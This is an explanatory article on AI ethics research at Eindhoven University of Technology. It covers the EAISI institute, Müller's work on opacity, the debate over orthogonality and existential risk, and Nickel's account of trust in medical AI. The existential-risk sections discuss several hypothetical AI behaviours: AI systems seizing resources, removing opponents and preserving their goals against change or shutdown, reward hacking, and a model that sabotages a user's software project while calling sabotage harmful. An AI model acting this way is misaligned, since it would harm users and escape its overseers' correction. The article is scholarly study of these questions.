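# Philosophy and ethics of AI at Eindhoven University of Technology

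## What is the Philosophy and Ethics group, and how is it tied to Eindhoven's AI institute?

Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e) is in the south of the Netherlands, in a manufacturing region that is home to companies such as Philips, NXP and ASML. Its Philosophy and Ethics group is part of the department of Industrial Engineering and Innovation Sciences. Members of the group ask what kind of knowledge engineers have, what gives an artefact its function, and whether a persuasive app or a social robot treats its users well. In its profile of the group, TU/e stresses the close study of particular technologies, often with mechanical engineers or climate scientists. Members have also proposed changes to philosophical theories, including Kantian ethics and the extended-mind hypothesis that tools can form part of a person's mind.

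Four present and former members wrote much of the group's work on artificial intelligence. Vincent C. Müller wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the ethics of AI and robotics. Philip Nickel works on trust, and Sven Nyholm and Lambèr Royakkers work on responsibility for what robots and automated cars do. AI became a priority for the whole university in 2019, when TU/e founded the Eindhoven Artificial Intelligence Systems Institute (EAISI, pronounced "easy") to coordinate AI research across its departments.

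### The institute

TU/e (2019) announced EAISI on 11 July of that year. The university would spend about €100 million over five years and hire fifty more professors for AI research and teaching, with a focus on algorithms inside machines such as robots and autonomous cars. EuroTech Universities, in *TU/e launches new AI institute* (2019), dated the official launch to the beginning of September. The €100 million included turnover from government sector funds and the cost of renovating the institute's future building, according to *Robots and people*, an early report by Cursor, the university's news site.

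TU/e's departments do the research that EAISI promotes, and the institute does not employ most of the researchers. It brings them together, helps write proposals and looks for funding. Its leaders explained this division of labour in a 2023 TU/e interview, *For AI research Eindhoven is the place to be*. Carlo van de Weijer had final responsibility for the institute, Wim Nuijten was its scientific director and Patricia Jaspers its managing director. They said EAISI had started with six departments and added three, and was attracting €25 to 30 million a year in outside funding for about thirty projects. This money usually paid for doctoral candidates, postdocs and engineering trainees.

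The research falls into three domains: data and algorithms, engineering systems, and humans and ethics. Nuijten gave a care robot as an example of a project that needs all three, because it is a machine, it learns from personal data, and somebody has to decide whether it may hand out medicines or only glasses of water. The philosophers work in the third domain, alongside psychologists, designers and researchers on human performance at work. Their place in it was modest from the start. Five "quartermasters" set up the institute, and the one who represented the human side, Wijnand IJsselsteijn, came from the neighbouring Human-Technology Interaction group.

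EAISI grew quickly and may now be near its end as a research institute. TU/e still listed it as one of its four research institutes in its Institutional Plan for 2026–2030. In January 2026, however, Cursor reported in *TU/e explores restructuring of its research institutes* that EAISI was unlikely to keep its current form. Van de Weijer, still the director, then led a task force on its future. By that time, about 1,100 researchers were affiliated with EAISI. He told Cursor in *How will EAISI move forward?* that external auditors had judged the institute favourably the summer before, but thought the university should apply its AI knowledge to its own work.

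In June 2026, the Executive Board chose a plan, described in Cursor's *TU/e shifts AI strategy*, under which EAISI would lose its status as a centrally funded institute and become an "acceleration platform" whose tasks the board had yet to define. Applied AI research would go to the other institutes and a data science academy, while fundamental research would stay in the departments. The university expected to take a final decision in December 2026. The plan probably threatens little of the philosophers' daily work, since their posts are in a department, but they could lose a central source of seed money.

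### Who was at Eindhoven, and when

Anthonie Meijers headed the Philosophy and Ethics group until 2019. Müller succeeded him as professor in May of that year, two months before the university announced EAISI, and stayed until 2022. He then moved to the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg on a Humboldt professorship, a German research prize worth €3.5 million, and kept a visiting post at Eindhoven. Before Eindhoven, according to TU/e's *Vincent C. Müller*, he spent two decades at a college in Thessaloniki and held an overlapping fellowship at Oxford from 2011 to 2015.

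Nickel, Nyholm and Royakkers had all published from Eindhoven before the institute, EAISI, existed, so Nickel's account of trust and the first work by Nyholm and Royakkers on responsibility did not come out of it. Nyholm later left for Utrecht and then Munich. Nickel was still organising workshops at Eindhoven in November 2025.

Carlos Zednik, a philosopher of cognitive science, came from the University of Magdeburg and was running an EAISI project by January 2021. Filippo Santoni de Sio, the most recent senior arrival, previously worked at Delft on human control of machines. He gave his inaugural lecture, *AI Ethics: from responsibility to democracy*, on 13 November 2025.

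### Grants, posts and a center

Müller received the group's largest single EAISI grant, €300,000 for the project "Opacity in AI: Analysis, Impact, Policy", which ran from 2021 to 2023. Philippe Verreault-Julien joined the project as a postdoc for 2021 and 2022. EAISI also funded two doctoral positions under Müller. Céline Budding began researching cognitive models for explainable AI in 2021, with Zednik as daily supervisor. Diego Morales Pérez began studying in 2022 whether metacognition, the capacity to monitor one's own thinking, could improve automated decision-making, with Patrik Hummel as daily supervisor.

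The group is also tied to the institute through its members. Gunter Bombaerts, an associate professor in the group, is also affiliated with EAISI. When the institute opened, it presented eleven of the university's AI researchers to the public, and TU/e's *AI researchers in the spotlight* included one philosopher, Elizabeth O'Neill, who studies how to evaluate whether AI systems are ethical. In April 2024 EAISI made Zednik one of its associates. The post carries some influence, at least formally. According to TU/e's *Zaharah Bukhsh and Carlos Zednik appointed associates* (2024), associates advise the management team and the scientific board and promote work across disciplines.

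These sums are small relative to the institute's planned budget of €100 million, of which Müller's grant was 0.3 per cent. Three of the six postdocs and doctoral candidates he lists at TU/e had EAISI funding. The group's larger source of money was a national programme, Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies, which brought about €5 million to Eindhoven. Zednik's later projects also have outside funders. The Dutch Research Council funds his work on explainable autonomous vehicles, which runs from 2022 to 2027, and the group's records list AlignAI, which he won with M. C. Willemsen in September 2024, under European Research Council awards.

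The philosophers also have their own centre, the Eindhoven Center for the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence. Most of its members come from the Philosophy and Ethics group, according to *Eindhoven Center for the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, a page by 4TU.Ethics, the ethics centre that the Dutch technical universities share. The Eindhoven centre aims to study philosophical issues in AI and to work with engineers, companies and policymakers. A typical event, the centre's *AI, Cognition, and Agency* (2025), was an afternoon of talks on generative art, neural implants, automated driving and artificial minds.

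### Opacity and the refused credit card

EAISI paid the philosophers mostly to study opacity, the condition in which the people affected by an AI system, or even its makers, cannot know how it reached its output. Müller had encountered it himself when, soon after his arrival, his Dutch bank rejected his online application for a credit card without giving a reason. He told Cursor that he would have demanded one from an employee in person, and on his reading the EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitled him to one. He thought the greatest danger of AI might be that people shift responsibility to "anonymous, untransparent systems".

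Müller (2021), in *Deep opacity undermines data protection and explainable artificial intelligence*, proposed that a black box is a problem only where someone has to justify a judgment or an action. A phone's spelling correction rarely needs to be justified, but a bank that refuses someone credit has judged that person, who can ask for the reasons.

Whether a bank can explain a loan decision depends on who doesn't understand its system. *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three cases. In shallow opacity, the data subjects do not know what the system does. For example, if the bank adds up points for income, age of account and missed payments, the applicant cannot see the table, but an employee could read it out, so disclosure would solve the problem. In standard black-box opacity, the analysts do not know either. If the bank has trained a neural network on thousands of old loans,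 its staff can see that the applicant's score fell below the threshold but cannot say why. Explainable AI, a family of methods for making such outputs understandable, aims to address this second case.

Deep opacity is worse because the analysts cannot possibly know what the system might do. Müller gave an example in 2019, though he did not yet apply the term to it. While a reporter was recording him, he pointed out that software might one day infer from the way he spoke that he would develop Alzheimer's disease in twenty years. Similarly, if nobody can foresee what a system will extract from the bank customer's payment history, nobody can tell him what he is consenting to when he hands it over, and the usual privacy protections become much less effective.

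This is a strong argument about consent, but it bears less directly on explanation, because deep opacity concerns what a system *might* do and the refusal is something it *did*. A bank could be unable to predict its system's future inferences and still reconstruct why the system refused this applicant in March. To apply to explainable AI, the argument needs another premise, perhaps that a decision is justified only if the bank also knows how the system would treat similar people. That premise is plausible where the worry is discrimination, since nobody can recognise unequal treatment from a single file. The word "possibly" also matters, because analysts who merely lack the right tools face only a standard black box, and better tools could reduce the number of cases that count as deep opacity.

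The idea predates EAISI's grant. Müller had lectured on privacy under opacity since 2017, and he lectured on deep opacity by name in November 2019, more than a year before the grant began. He published the 2025 version after leaving for Erlangen.

Zednik approached the same problem by asking what a good explanation would have to contain. He first posted *Solving the Black Box Problem* in March 2019, so it too is older than EAISI. In his view, whether a system is opaque depends on the person, and different people need to know different things about it. He took his scheme for explanations from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished between what a system computes and why, how it carries out the computation, and where in the hardware this happens.

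Under this scheme, each person in the bank example has a different question. The applicant wants to know why he was turned down, and a proper answer cites facts about him that affected the system's decision, such as two late payments. The loan officer needs to know what the system does in general and when it can go wrong. An engineer repairing the system needs to know how it turns an application into a score, and which parts of the network produce that score. The applicant could not learn why he was turned down from a printout of the network's parameters, and knowing about the late payments would not help the engineer find what to repair.

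These norms for explanations leave open how much the bank owes its customer. If it truthfully told him that his postcode counted against him, he would have an explanation but very likely also a grievance.

Zednik then worked with Budding, with EAISI funding, to develop the comparison between AI systems and minds. Psychologists explain behaviour with cognitive models, which describe the internal representations and operations that lead from a stimulus to a response. Explanations in explainable AI mostly lack such models. Zednik concluded in a lecture abstract, *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?* (Umeå University, 2023), that these explanations are deficient by the standards of cognitive science, and that explainable AI needs cognitive models if it is to promote fairness, robustness and high performance. Budding and Zednik (2024) presented a paper with the same title at the annual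 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society.

In the credit case, a common technique identifies which items in an application weighed most in one decision, and it might pick out the postcode. A cognitive model might also show that the network combines postcode, employer and age of account into an internal stand-in for recent immigration, and lowers the score whenever that stand-in is high. The bank would then know that deleting the postcode from its forms will not help, and it could predict which future applicants the system will treat unfairly.

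It is unclear whether anyone can build such models. In *Toward Cognitive Models in Explainable AI*, a talk based on joint work with Zednik, Budding put some hope in mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal parameters to work out the algorithm it has learned, but called the results so far preliminary. The method is attractive because it checks observed behaviour against the network's internal workings. The title of the EAISI project describes cognitive models as "surrogate models", simpler stand-ins for the opaque system. The check is needed because a surrogate could reproduce every one of the bank's decisions by a different process, and the applicant would then receive a clear but false explanation of his refusal.

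The whole programme depends on a likeness between networks and brains, and Zednik holds that the likeness is close. He told Cursor in *The future of AI* that both are complex systems that learn from their environment, so researchers could study networks with methods like those they use on people and animals. The claim that fairness *requires* cognitive models looks harder to defend. A bank can compare refusal rates between groups of applicants without any theory of what goes on inside the network. With a cognitive model, the bank could also explain a disparity and predict outcomes for new cases, which is valuable, but a regulator could act on the refusal rates alone.

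### How far the tie reaches

There is little sign that the philosophers the AI institute pays have led its engineers to build anything differently. The projects have produced papers, talks and workshops, but their public descriptions mention no design that engineers changed on a philosopher's advice.

Zednik's vehicle project is the closest to practical engineering. Michela Ghezzi, who works on it, presented its plan at the Eindhoven Center for the Philosophy of AI in May 2025. Human drivers understand what is happening around them by using mental schemata, structures they build up from experience. Ghezzi asks what internal representations an autonomous vehicle has, how closely they resemble those schemata, and whether the resemblance helps or hinders the vehicle's grasp of a situation. Ghezzi plans to infer the representations from the vehicle's responses to controlled stimuli, much as a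 psychologist would. If the representations turn out to hinder the vehicle, the last task is to recommend how engineers should rethink them. In 2025 the work was still a theoretical framework for a four-year study.

Zednik may also have a slower influence by teaching future engineers and helping to develop international (ISO) standards for AI on privacy, transparency and accountability. He has also argued with the institute's leadership in public. In the Cursor interview, Nuijten, a computer scientist, sounded more worried than Zednik. Nuijten asked him what accountability is worth once humans can no longer stop a machine, and whether any less intelligent species has flourished beside a more intelligent one. Zednik replied that a sufficiently autonomous system might one day bear responsibility itself, as children come to do, and that cockroaches coexist with humans very successfully.

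EAISI has itself tried to influence AI policy. In the 2023 interview with TU/e, van de Weijer said that some of the planned European rules on AI would clearly block innovation. Two weeks earlier, he said, "we went straight to Brussels" to submit an amendment to members of the European Parliament on behalf of all European universities. He did not say what the amendment would change, and he did not mention any involvement by the philosophers. In the same interview, he defended Europe's focus on protecting the individual as the only acceptable approach, though a slow one. Müller had been warmer about regulation in 2019, when he called the data protection law a major step in the right direction, but he had left his Eindhoven chair by the time of the Brussels trip.

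## What did Vincent Müller argue about AI ethics and the risk from superintelligence?

Müller finished the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* during his first year at Eindhoven, and it was published in April 2020. The field was young, with few settled issues and no authoritative overview, so he proposed his own way of organizing it. He counted something as a problem for AI ethics only if we do not readily know the right thing to do. By this test, theft with the help of AI is not an ethical problem, but whether such a theft could be permissible under certain circumstances is one.

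Müller argued that the press treated ethics as a forecast of what technology would do, as though everyone already knew what would be best, and that businesses used the word "ethical" much as they had used "green". He wanted to deflate worries that would later look quaint, like the old fear that trains were too fast for souls, and keep the ones that would turn out to matter, like the fear that cars would kill children.

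Müller began the entry with AI systems as objects, meaning tools that people make and use. In this part he discussed privacy, manipulation, opacity, bias, human-robot interaction, employment and autonomous machines. He then turned to AI systems as subjects and asked whether a machine could have duties or rights. He ended with superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans in general intellectual ability.

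Superintelligence fits Müller's test poorly. People disagree about whether a machine could exterminate humanity and how to prevent it, which look like questions of forecasting and engineering, but hardly anyone doubts that letting it happen would be wrong. The topic probably still belongs in AI ethics because its concepts are unclear. Müller complained that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects superintelligence to turn out well, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warns against it, both seemed to treat intelligence as a single scale, and that neither discussed intelligence at length in his books.

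### The 2026 revision

Müller revised the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* while at Erlangen, and the new text describes AI as it stood in early 2026. He thought the old structure had held up reasonably well, but he replaced its grouping into objects and subjects with a sequence of ten debates. Employment is now part of a long section on society, politics and economics, which also covers energy use and the distribution of wealth. Policy, which he used to discuss under each issue, now has its own short section because he thinks policy debates have largely separated from philosophy.

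Müller kept the test but loosened it slightly. Everyone knows that building a dangerous virus is wrong, so the act itself raises no ethical question. But a language model might make the act easier, and Müller now includes the question of where AI enables such acts in his subject.

The revision also gives five reasons for not framing AI ethics entirely as a matter of risk. Some moral considerations do not concern consequences. For example, an employer who secretly reads a worker's messages wrongs her even if this has no consequences. Where consequences do matter, people still have to argue about how to evaluate them. Working out the technical means of avoiding a bad outcome is not ethics. Some of the harm is already happening, so it is no longer a risk. Finally, Müller wants AI ethics to offer a positive vision of the future.

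The point about technical means separates ethics from alignment, the engineering work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals and values that people intend. Müller considers alignment highly important for society and closely related to ethics, but not identical to it. In practice, the two are hard to separate. His section on controlling superintelligence lists philosophical questions that alignment raises, including what values are and which ones to select. An engineer who decides whose ratings will train a model is already deciding part of which values to select, whether or not she thinks of it as ethics.

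Müller's treatment of existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, changed more in tone than in substance between 2020 and 2026. In 2020 he asked whether the "singularity", the point at which AI development escapes human control, was just a myth about fictional machines. He wrote that it did not matter whether it came in 30, 300 or 3,000 years. In 2026 he changed the figures to 3, 30 or 3,000. He now reports that avoiding extinction has become a common theme at the major AI companies. He also cites the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who argue that people who dismiss the danger rely on "survival stories" as speculative as the stories of doom. He mentions his own objection to the risk argument in half a sentence, alongside a paper that defends the argument, and does not choose between them.

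### Rights for robots

Between the two versions, Müller returned to AI systems as subjects in *Is it time for robot rights?* (2021), published while he was at Eindhoven. Philosophers call something a moral patient if others have obligations towards it. The usual way to decide whether a robot is a moral patient is to ask whether it meets some condition, such as being able to suffer. Several authors have tried to avoid that question. Mark Coeckelbergh proposed a "relational turn", on which how we relate to robots matters more than what they are like inside. John Danaher defended a form of behaviourism, on which we should treat a robot as having moral status if it consistently behaves like a being that has it.

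Müller rejected these proposals as unmotivated and thought their consequences highly problematic. He granted that it is hard to know whether another being has moral status, and that we should take seriously the human tendency to empathise with things that have none.

Müller seems right to reject the relational view. If people's moral status depended on how others treated them, slave owners who treated people as tools would have wronged nobody. Behaviourism is harder to dismiss, because behaviour is most of the evidence we have that animals feel pain. But a chatbot that has learned from human writing will describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any, so its behaviour is much weaker evidence than a dog's.

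The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes a trend towards the view that sentience, the capacity to feel, is at least necessary for moral status. It also describes a worry that follows from this view, that people might create new suffering by making conscious machines. On whether machines can be moral *agents*, with duties of their own, Müller is tempted to say that current AI has preferences but no real values, since it cannot reflect on its values or change them. His objection to the risk argument depends on what a machine that could do so would be like.

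### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examined the standard argument that AI might wipe out humanity. Michael Cannon was a member of the Philosophy and Ethics group whom Müller supervised. They wrote the paper at Eindhoven after EAISI had opened, but their acknowledgements mention no grant from it. They reconstructed the argument as follows:

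- **Singularity claim.** Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
- **Orthogonality thesis.** Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
- **Conclusion.** Superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

The singularity claim rests on the idea that an AI system as clever as its makers could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The argument also needs Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because a superintelligence that was bound to be good would not threaten anyone. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true under the right interpretation of "intelligence", but that each needs a different interpretation, so the conclusion does not follow.

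Bostrom's best-known example of the problem is an AI system that has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, becomes superintelligent, and turns the whole world, including the people, into paperclips.

If the system has *general* intelligence, it greatly outdoes humans in virtually every domain, which is how Bostrom defines superintelligence. Those domains include moral reasoning. A person raised by her parents to count grains of sand could ask herself whether this was worth doing, and stop. A machine that reasons far better than she does should also be able to consider whether paperclips are worth a single life. We can then no longer assume that a very intelligent system might have any goal at all, which puts the orthogonality thesis in doubt.

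A system with only *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal, would never question its goal of making paperclips. Orthogonality therefore holds, but it is less clear why anyone should fear such a system. Chess programs have this kind of intelligence to a superhuman degree, but only within chess. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that realises it would win more often if it had more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and no living opponents. Müller and Cannon reply that this computer would have to step outside the "frame" of chess and work out what else in the world is relevant, an ability they regard as a mark of general intelligence. If the machine can discover that its power supply matters to its goal, there seems to be no reason it would stop before discovering that the goal itself is open to question.

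Müller and Cannon illustrate this with fourteen thoughts that a vastly improved Go program might have. Under the risk argument, the program can have four of them, such as that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or that it cannot win once somebody turns it off. The argument requires that the program cannot have the other ten, such as that stabbing a human hurts them, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason to draw the line there.

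Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. Its defenders could say that no goal is better than any other, so reflection could not lead a machine to a better one. But then human extinction would be bad only by the defenders' own standards, and they could not argue with someone who welcomed it. Alternatively, the defenders could say that the machine might see what is right but have no motivation to do it. Müller and Cannon accept that this is possible, but they ask whether moral insight can exist without motivation, and whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous. They add that the argument would no longer need orthogonality if it were repaired this way.

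### Why would it give up paperclips?

Müller and Cannon ended by admitting they could be wrong. One of them posted a summary, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, on the forum LessWrong and asked readers to look for mistakes.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician in Gothenburg, argued in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that both premises require only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could reflect on its goal. But to decide whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal, it needs a standard of comparison, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. By that standard, switching to ecosystems is nearly always a mistake.

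Keeping one's goal is therefore a means to almost any goal, as are staying alive and acquiring resources. The claim that very different agents would adopt the same few means is called instrumental convergence. Häggström allows for exceptions. For example, a stronger AI could capture the maximiser, promise it a mountain of paperclips if it changed its goal, and threaten to destroy every paperclip in reach if it refused. The maximiser would then change its goal, but only because this led to more paperclips.

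He similarly argues that the Go program can consider the thoughts on the forbidden list, such as the thought that killing all humans has negative utility. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, that thought is false, and a highly intelligent system will reject it as it would reject the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.

That reply assumes that moral words refer to the agent's own goals, which is close to what Müller and Cannon dispute. Häggström sees this and admits that part of his reasoning is circular. He says he would be wrong if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them compelled it to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it. Even if it held, humans might not be safe. If morality required maximizing pleasure, a moral superintelligence might replace us with something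 that experiences pleasure more efficiently.

Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that humans do revise their goals. But they also remark that people often do this when two of their goals conflict, and a paperclip maximiser has only one goal, so we can infer little about such a machine from humans. We may be able to infer more about real AI systems if training leaves them with several competing goals, though nothing guarantees that we will like the goal that prevails.

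Leonard Dung, who wrote his reply at Müller's research centre in Erlangen, also thinks the objection fails. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), he points out that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence only from final goals, not from moral reasoning, so a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world without caring about their recommendations.

Some philosophers, called internalists, hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without being at least somewhat motivated to do it. Dung shows that this view does not help Müller and Cannon, although it seems to. A strict internalist can accept that a professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and never be moved by it, and says only that her moral judgements are not sincere. Likewise, internalism does not rule out a machine that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into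 paperclips. It implies only that the machine's declaration was insincere.

Dung also has evidence from engineering. In reinforcement learning, developers specify a reward and the system learns to collect as much of it as possible. They can choose almost any reward, even a silly one, and some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because this earned points. He leaves open whether a superintelligence's much broader abilities could also come from almost any reward.

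That question matters because "could have any goal" is a weak claim. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, immoral superintelligences would be possible but unlikely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people who worry about AI go from saying hostile goals are possible to saying they are likely. This seems a better objection than Müller and Cannon's. Dung's answer, that moral ability is not moral motivation, is enough to defend the possibility of immoral superintelligences, but it does not establish how likely they are.

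### Could a purely instrumental system be catastrophic?

Müller and Cannon concede that highly capable instrumental AI can cause significant damage if people design or use it badly, and that this may be a catastrophic risk. They deny only that such a system would be a general superintelligence or the product of a singularity.

The concession is probably larger than they intended. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders, and general intelligence to a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. The general considers far more than the soldier does, but everything she does in the example is still instrumental, because she never asks whether the war is worth winning. A paperclip maximiser with her abilities would understand power supplies, money and the people who might switch it off, and could do so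 without ever asking whether paperclips are worth making.

Dung notes that an AI system might overpower humanity even if it surpassed us in only a few strategically important domains. A defender of the risk argument could therefore drop the word "superintelligent" and claim that AI may come to plan better than humans in areas such as hacking and persuasion, regardless of how well it understands ethics. This version uses one notion of intelligence throughout, so Müller and Cannon's objection does not apply to it. Its defender still has to show that people will build such a system, that its goals will be harmful and that nobody will stop it in time.

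A model's conduct could contradict its moral answers. For example, it might sabotage a stranger's software project while carrying out a task but, when someone asks it separately, say that such sabotage would be harmful.

The developers of such a model could not infer from its good answers that it would behave well. The case would fit Dung's distinction between ability and motivation. But it would not show that the model understood the harm and decided to ignore it, because the model might not have considered the harm during the sabotage. It would also leave open whether a more intelligent system would consider the harm more often, as Müller and Cannon would expect.

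### Why discuss an improbable risk?

Müller has consistently held that the risk is worth discussing despite his objection. In the 2020 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he wrote that even people with compelling arguments against the singularity may still be wrong, since philosophy is not a secure science and AI research may not be one either. When the possible harm is this large, even a small chance of being wrong justifies the discussion. He and Cannon gave the same reason at the end of their paper, and he repeated it in 2026.

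This is a good argument for research, which is cheap, but a much weaker one for expensive precautions. Taken far enough, it becomes what philosophers call fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of an enormous loss or gain outweighs large benefits we can confidently foresee. Müller discusses fanaticism in the revision and says that being too risky and being too cautious both have drawbacks. Deciding whether, for example, halting the development of advanced AI would be too cautious requires at least a rough probability of catastrophe, and he does not offer one there.

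## Can an AI system be trusted, or only relied on?

Philip Nickel's work on trust concerns tools that hospitals already use, such as programs that predict which patients will need to be readmitted. Doctors rely on these tools in the sense that they act expecting them to work. Trust seems to require more. Someone who trusts a friend with a secret also thinks the friend ought to keep it, and will feel betrayed if he does not.

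Joshua Hatherley's *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020) illustrates the difference between reliance and trust with a burglar who has watched a woman leave her house at nine every Monday. He relies on her to do it again, but she would not wrong him by staying at home. A man with chronic pain who has seen the same doctor for fifteen years trusts her to help, and she has an obligation to try. A diagnostic program fits neither case well, because it is supposed to serve the person who depends on it but cannot have obligations or take the blame.

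Nickel was at first doubtful about trust in technology. In 2010, he and two co-authors compared two families of theories. On rational-choice theories, trusting someone means calculating that they will probably do what you need. Machines can meet this standard, but it hardly differs from what engineers call reliability, the probability that an item will work without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. On the other theories, trusting someone also means believing they have a motive, such as goodwill. They applied these theories to the most promising candidates, intelligent systems that interact with users and large systems made up of people and machines. They concluded that this fuller notion of trust does not straightforwardly apply, and that any notion that did apply would have to be very different from trust between people.

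### Letting a machine settle a question

In *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, Nickel (2022) proposed a different notion of trust: a clinician trusts an AI application if she is disposed to give it discretionary authority over practically important questions because of what she expects of it. He wrote the paper at Eindhoven after EAISI had opened, but with funding from the Dutch Research Council and the national programme on disruptive technologies.

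The idea of discretion comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. People have discretion when no rule settles a question in advance, although they may know which factors to weigh. A doctor uses discretion when deciding whether to give a frail patient a particular treatment. If she once judged from the chart and her own observations but now goes mostly by a colour-coded risk score, she has handed some of her discretion to the software.

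She must also have two expectations of the software. She predicts that it will usually get the answer right, and she thinks that it *ought* to, because that is what it is for. This is the sense in which a brake ought to stop a car, and it does not require the software to have a conscience. Nickel adds that when a program labels a patient "high risk", it presents something as true, so its users can hold it to standards like those for human assertions.

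Trust requires both giving the system authority and having expectations of it. A clinician does not trust the software if she follows it only because she has no other option, or if she thinks well of it but never lets its output settle a question.

Nickel assigns the obligation behind this "ought" to the people who design and deploy the application, since they invited the clinician's trust by offering it for this purpose. He calls the application itself "the object, but not the bearer" of the obligation. Its designers and deployers owe it to the clinician to ensure that it does its job without undermining values such as fairness, well-being and transparency. She will probably never meet them, and Nickel compares her to someone quarantined at home who comes to trust whoever delivers the parcels, without knowing whether it is one person or several. In *Trust in engineering*, Nickel similarly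 describes engineers as people who "stand behind" the things we rely on.

### A thousand scans

In this example, with invented numbers, a hospital screens 1,000 people, ten of whom have cancer. An AI tool clears 700 scans, and no doctor reads them. Radiologists read the other 300 and find eight cancers. The remaining two cancers are in the scans the tool cleared.

Here, the tool's output determines whether a doctor needs to look at a scan at all. If a radiologist had instead read all 1,000 scans and used the tool only to decide which to read first, she would have relied on it without giving it any authority over who was healthy.

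But trust requires more than leaving scans unread. Suppose the developer sold the tool only for sorting the queue, and the radiologist stopped reading the lowest-ranked scans because she had never found a cancer in them. She would be relying on a pattern, as the burglar does, and would have mainly herself to blame for the two missed cancers. Ferrario and colleagues, whom Nickel criticises, call this lack of monitoring "simple trust". Now suppose the developer sold the tool for clearing scans, and she stopped reading them for that reason. Her behaviour is the same, but her reliance has become trust, because she can now complain that the tool ought to have worked and has someone to complain to.

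The two missed cancers do not yet show that the developer failed the radiologist. If it promised that the tool would flag nine cancers in ten, a tool that performed exactly as promised would still miss two or more out of ten about 26 per cent of the time. The developer is now obliged to examine the two scans, compare results from other hospitals, and warn all of them if the tool is missing more cancers than promised. If the developer already knew that the tool did badly on certain patients and kept quiet, it wronged the radiologist even if the overall figure was accurate.

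The hospital trusted the developer, but it also deployed the tool, so it has obligations to its own radiologists and patients. It should tell the two patients what happened and have doctors read the other 698 cleared scans if the misses look like more than bad luck. It should also have been checking the tool from the start, though this is difficult. A doctor who reread 70 of the 700 cleared scans at random would have had only a 19 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two cancers. The hospital would need to combine such samples over many months to learn much.

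Someone also had to choose how cautious the tool should be. Suppose a stricter setting would have cleared 500 scans and missed one cancer. Doctors would then have read 200 more scans to find one more cancer. Whether a scan shows cancer is a question of fact, but someone has to weigh whether finding one more cancer is worth 200 more readings, and Hart called this kind of weighing discretion. If the developer chose the setting and nobody at the hospital knew there was a choice, the radiologist handed over that decision too, without realising it. *AI and Its Shifting Roles in the Therapeutic Relationship* raises the related worry that patients have to accept the priorities of programmers they will never meet, which brings a form of paternalism back into medicine.

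Nickel gives clinicians four questions to ask before they hand over authority:

- Which question will the tool answer?
- Are there good reasons to let it?
- Does the clinician have access to those reasons?
- Does the tool's authority have proper limits?

A good reason could be that the tool makes fewer mistakes than the clinician, and Nickel thinks this can hold even if the tool's workings are opaque. The reason could also be practical, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions across a ward. The radiologist should know which kind of reason she has, because a tool that saves time may not find more cancers.

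The question about limits covers several dangers. Managers might use the tool to compare doctors' performance, which the doctors never agreed to. Radiologists who no longer read ordinary scans might lose some skill. Clinicians may also trust automation when their own judgment should warn them not to, for example by starting from a computer's diagnosis and correcting it too little. Nickel's evidence for this tendency dates from 2012 and 2018, so it shows that the danger is real but not how much doctors defer to current systems.

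### Is trust in AI a category mistake?

Mark Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argued that AI is not the kind of thing anyone can trust. He accepts that an AI system can be competent, and that people can have confidence in it and be vulnerable to what it does, but he argues that it cannot betray them. People feel disappointed rather than betrayed when their dog tears up the couch or their lift breaks down, and Ryan thinks the same is true of AI. He also argues that being trustworthy requires the right motive. An employer who treats women well only because he fears legal sanctions is reliable but not trustworthy, and an AI system has neither goodwill nor a commitment to anyone. Ryan thinks calling AI trustworthy is also harmful because it diverts responsibility from the companies that make and use AI.

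Hatherley agrees and compares trusting an AI system to trusting the sun to rise. The comparison is weak because nobody made the sun for a purpose or invited anyone to depend on it, whereas the hospital's screening tool has a function and people who can answer for it.

Nickel and Ryan disagree less than they seem to. Ryan has no objection to trusting developers or companies, and says in his discussion of eBay that users rely on the website but trust the company. Nickel leaves open whether trust in AI is ultimately just trust in people, and sketches a version of his account in which it is. Their disagreement is then mostly about whether to call the doctor's attitude to the software "trust". Nickel does so because the doctor accepts the software's output, not an engineer's opinion, and good engineers can produce bad software. This shows that she has to assess the software separately from its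 makers, but not that she trusts it, since she would have to assess a lift in the same way.

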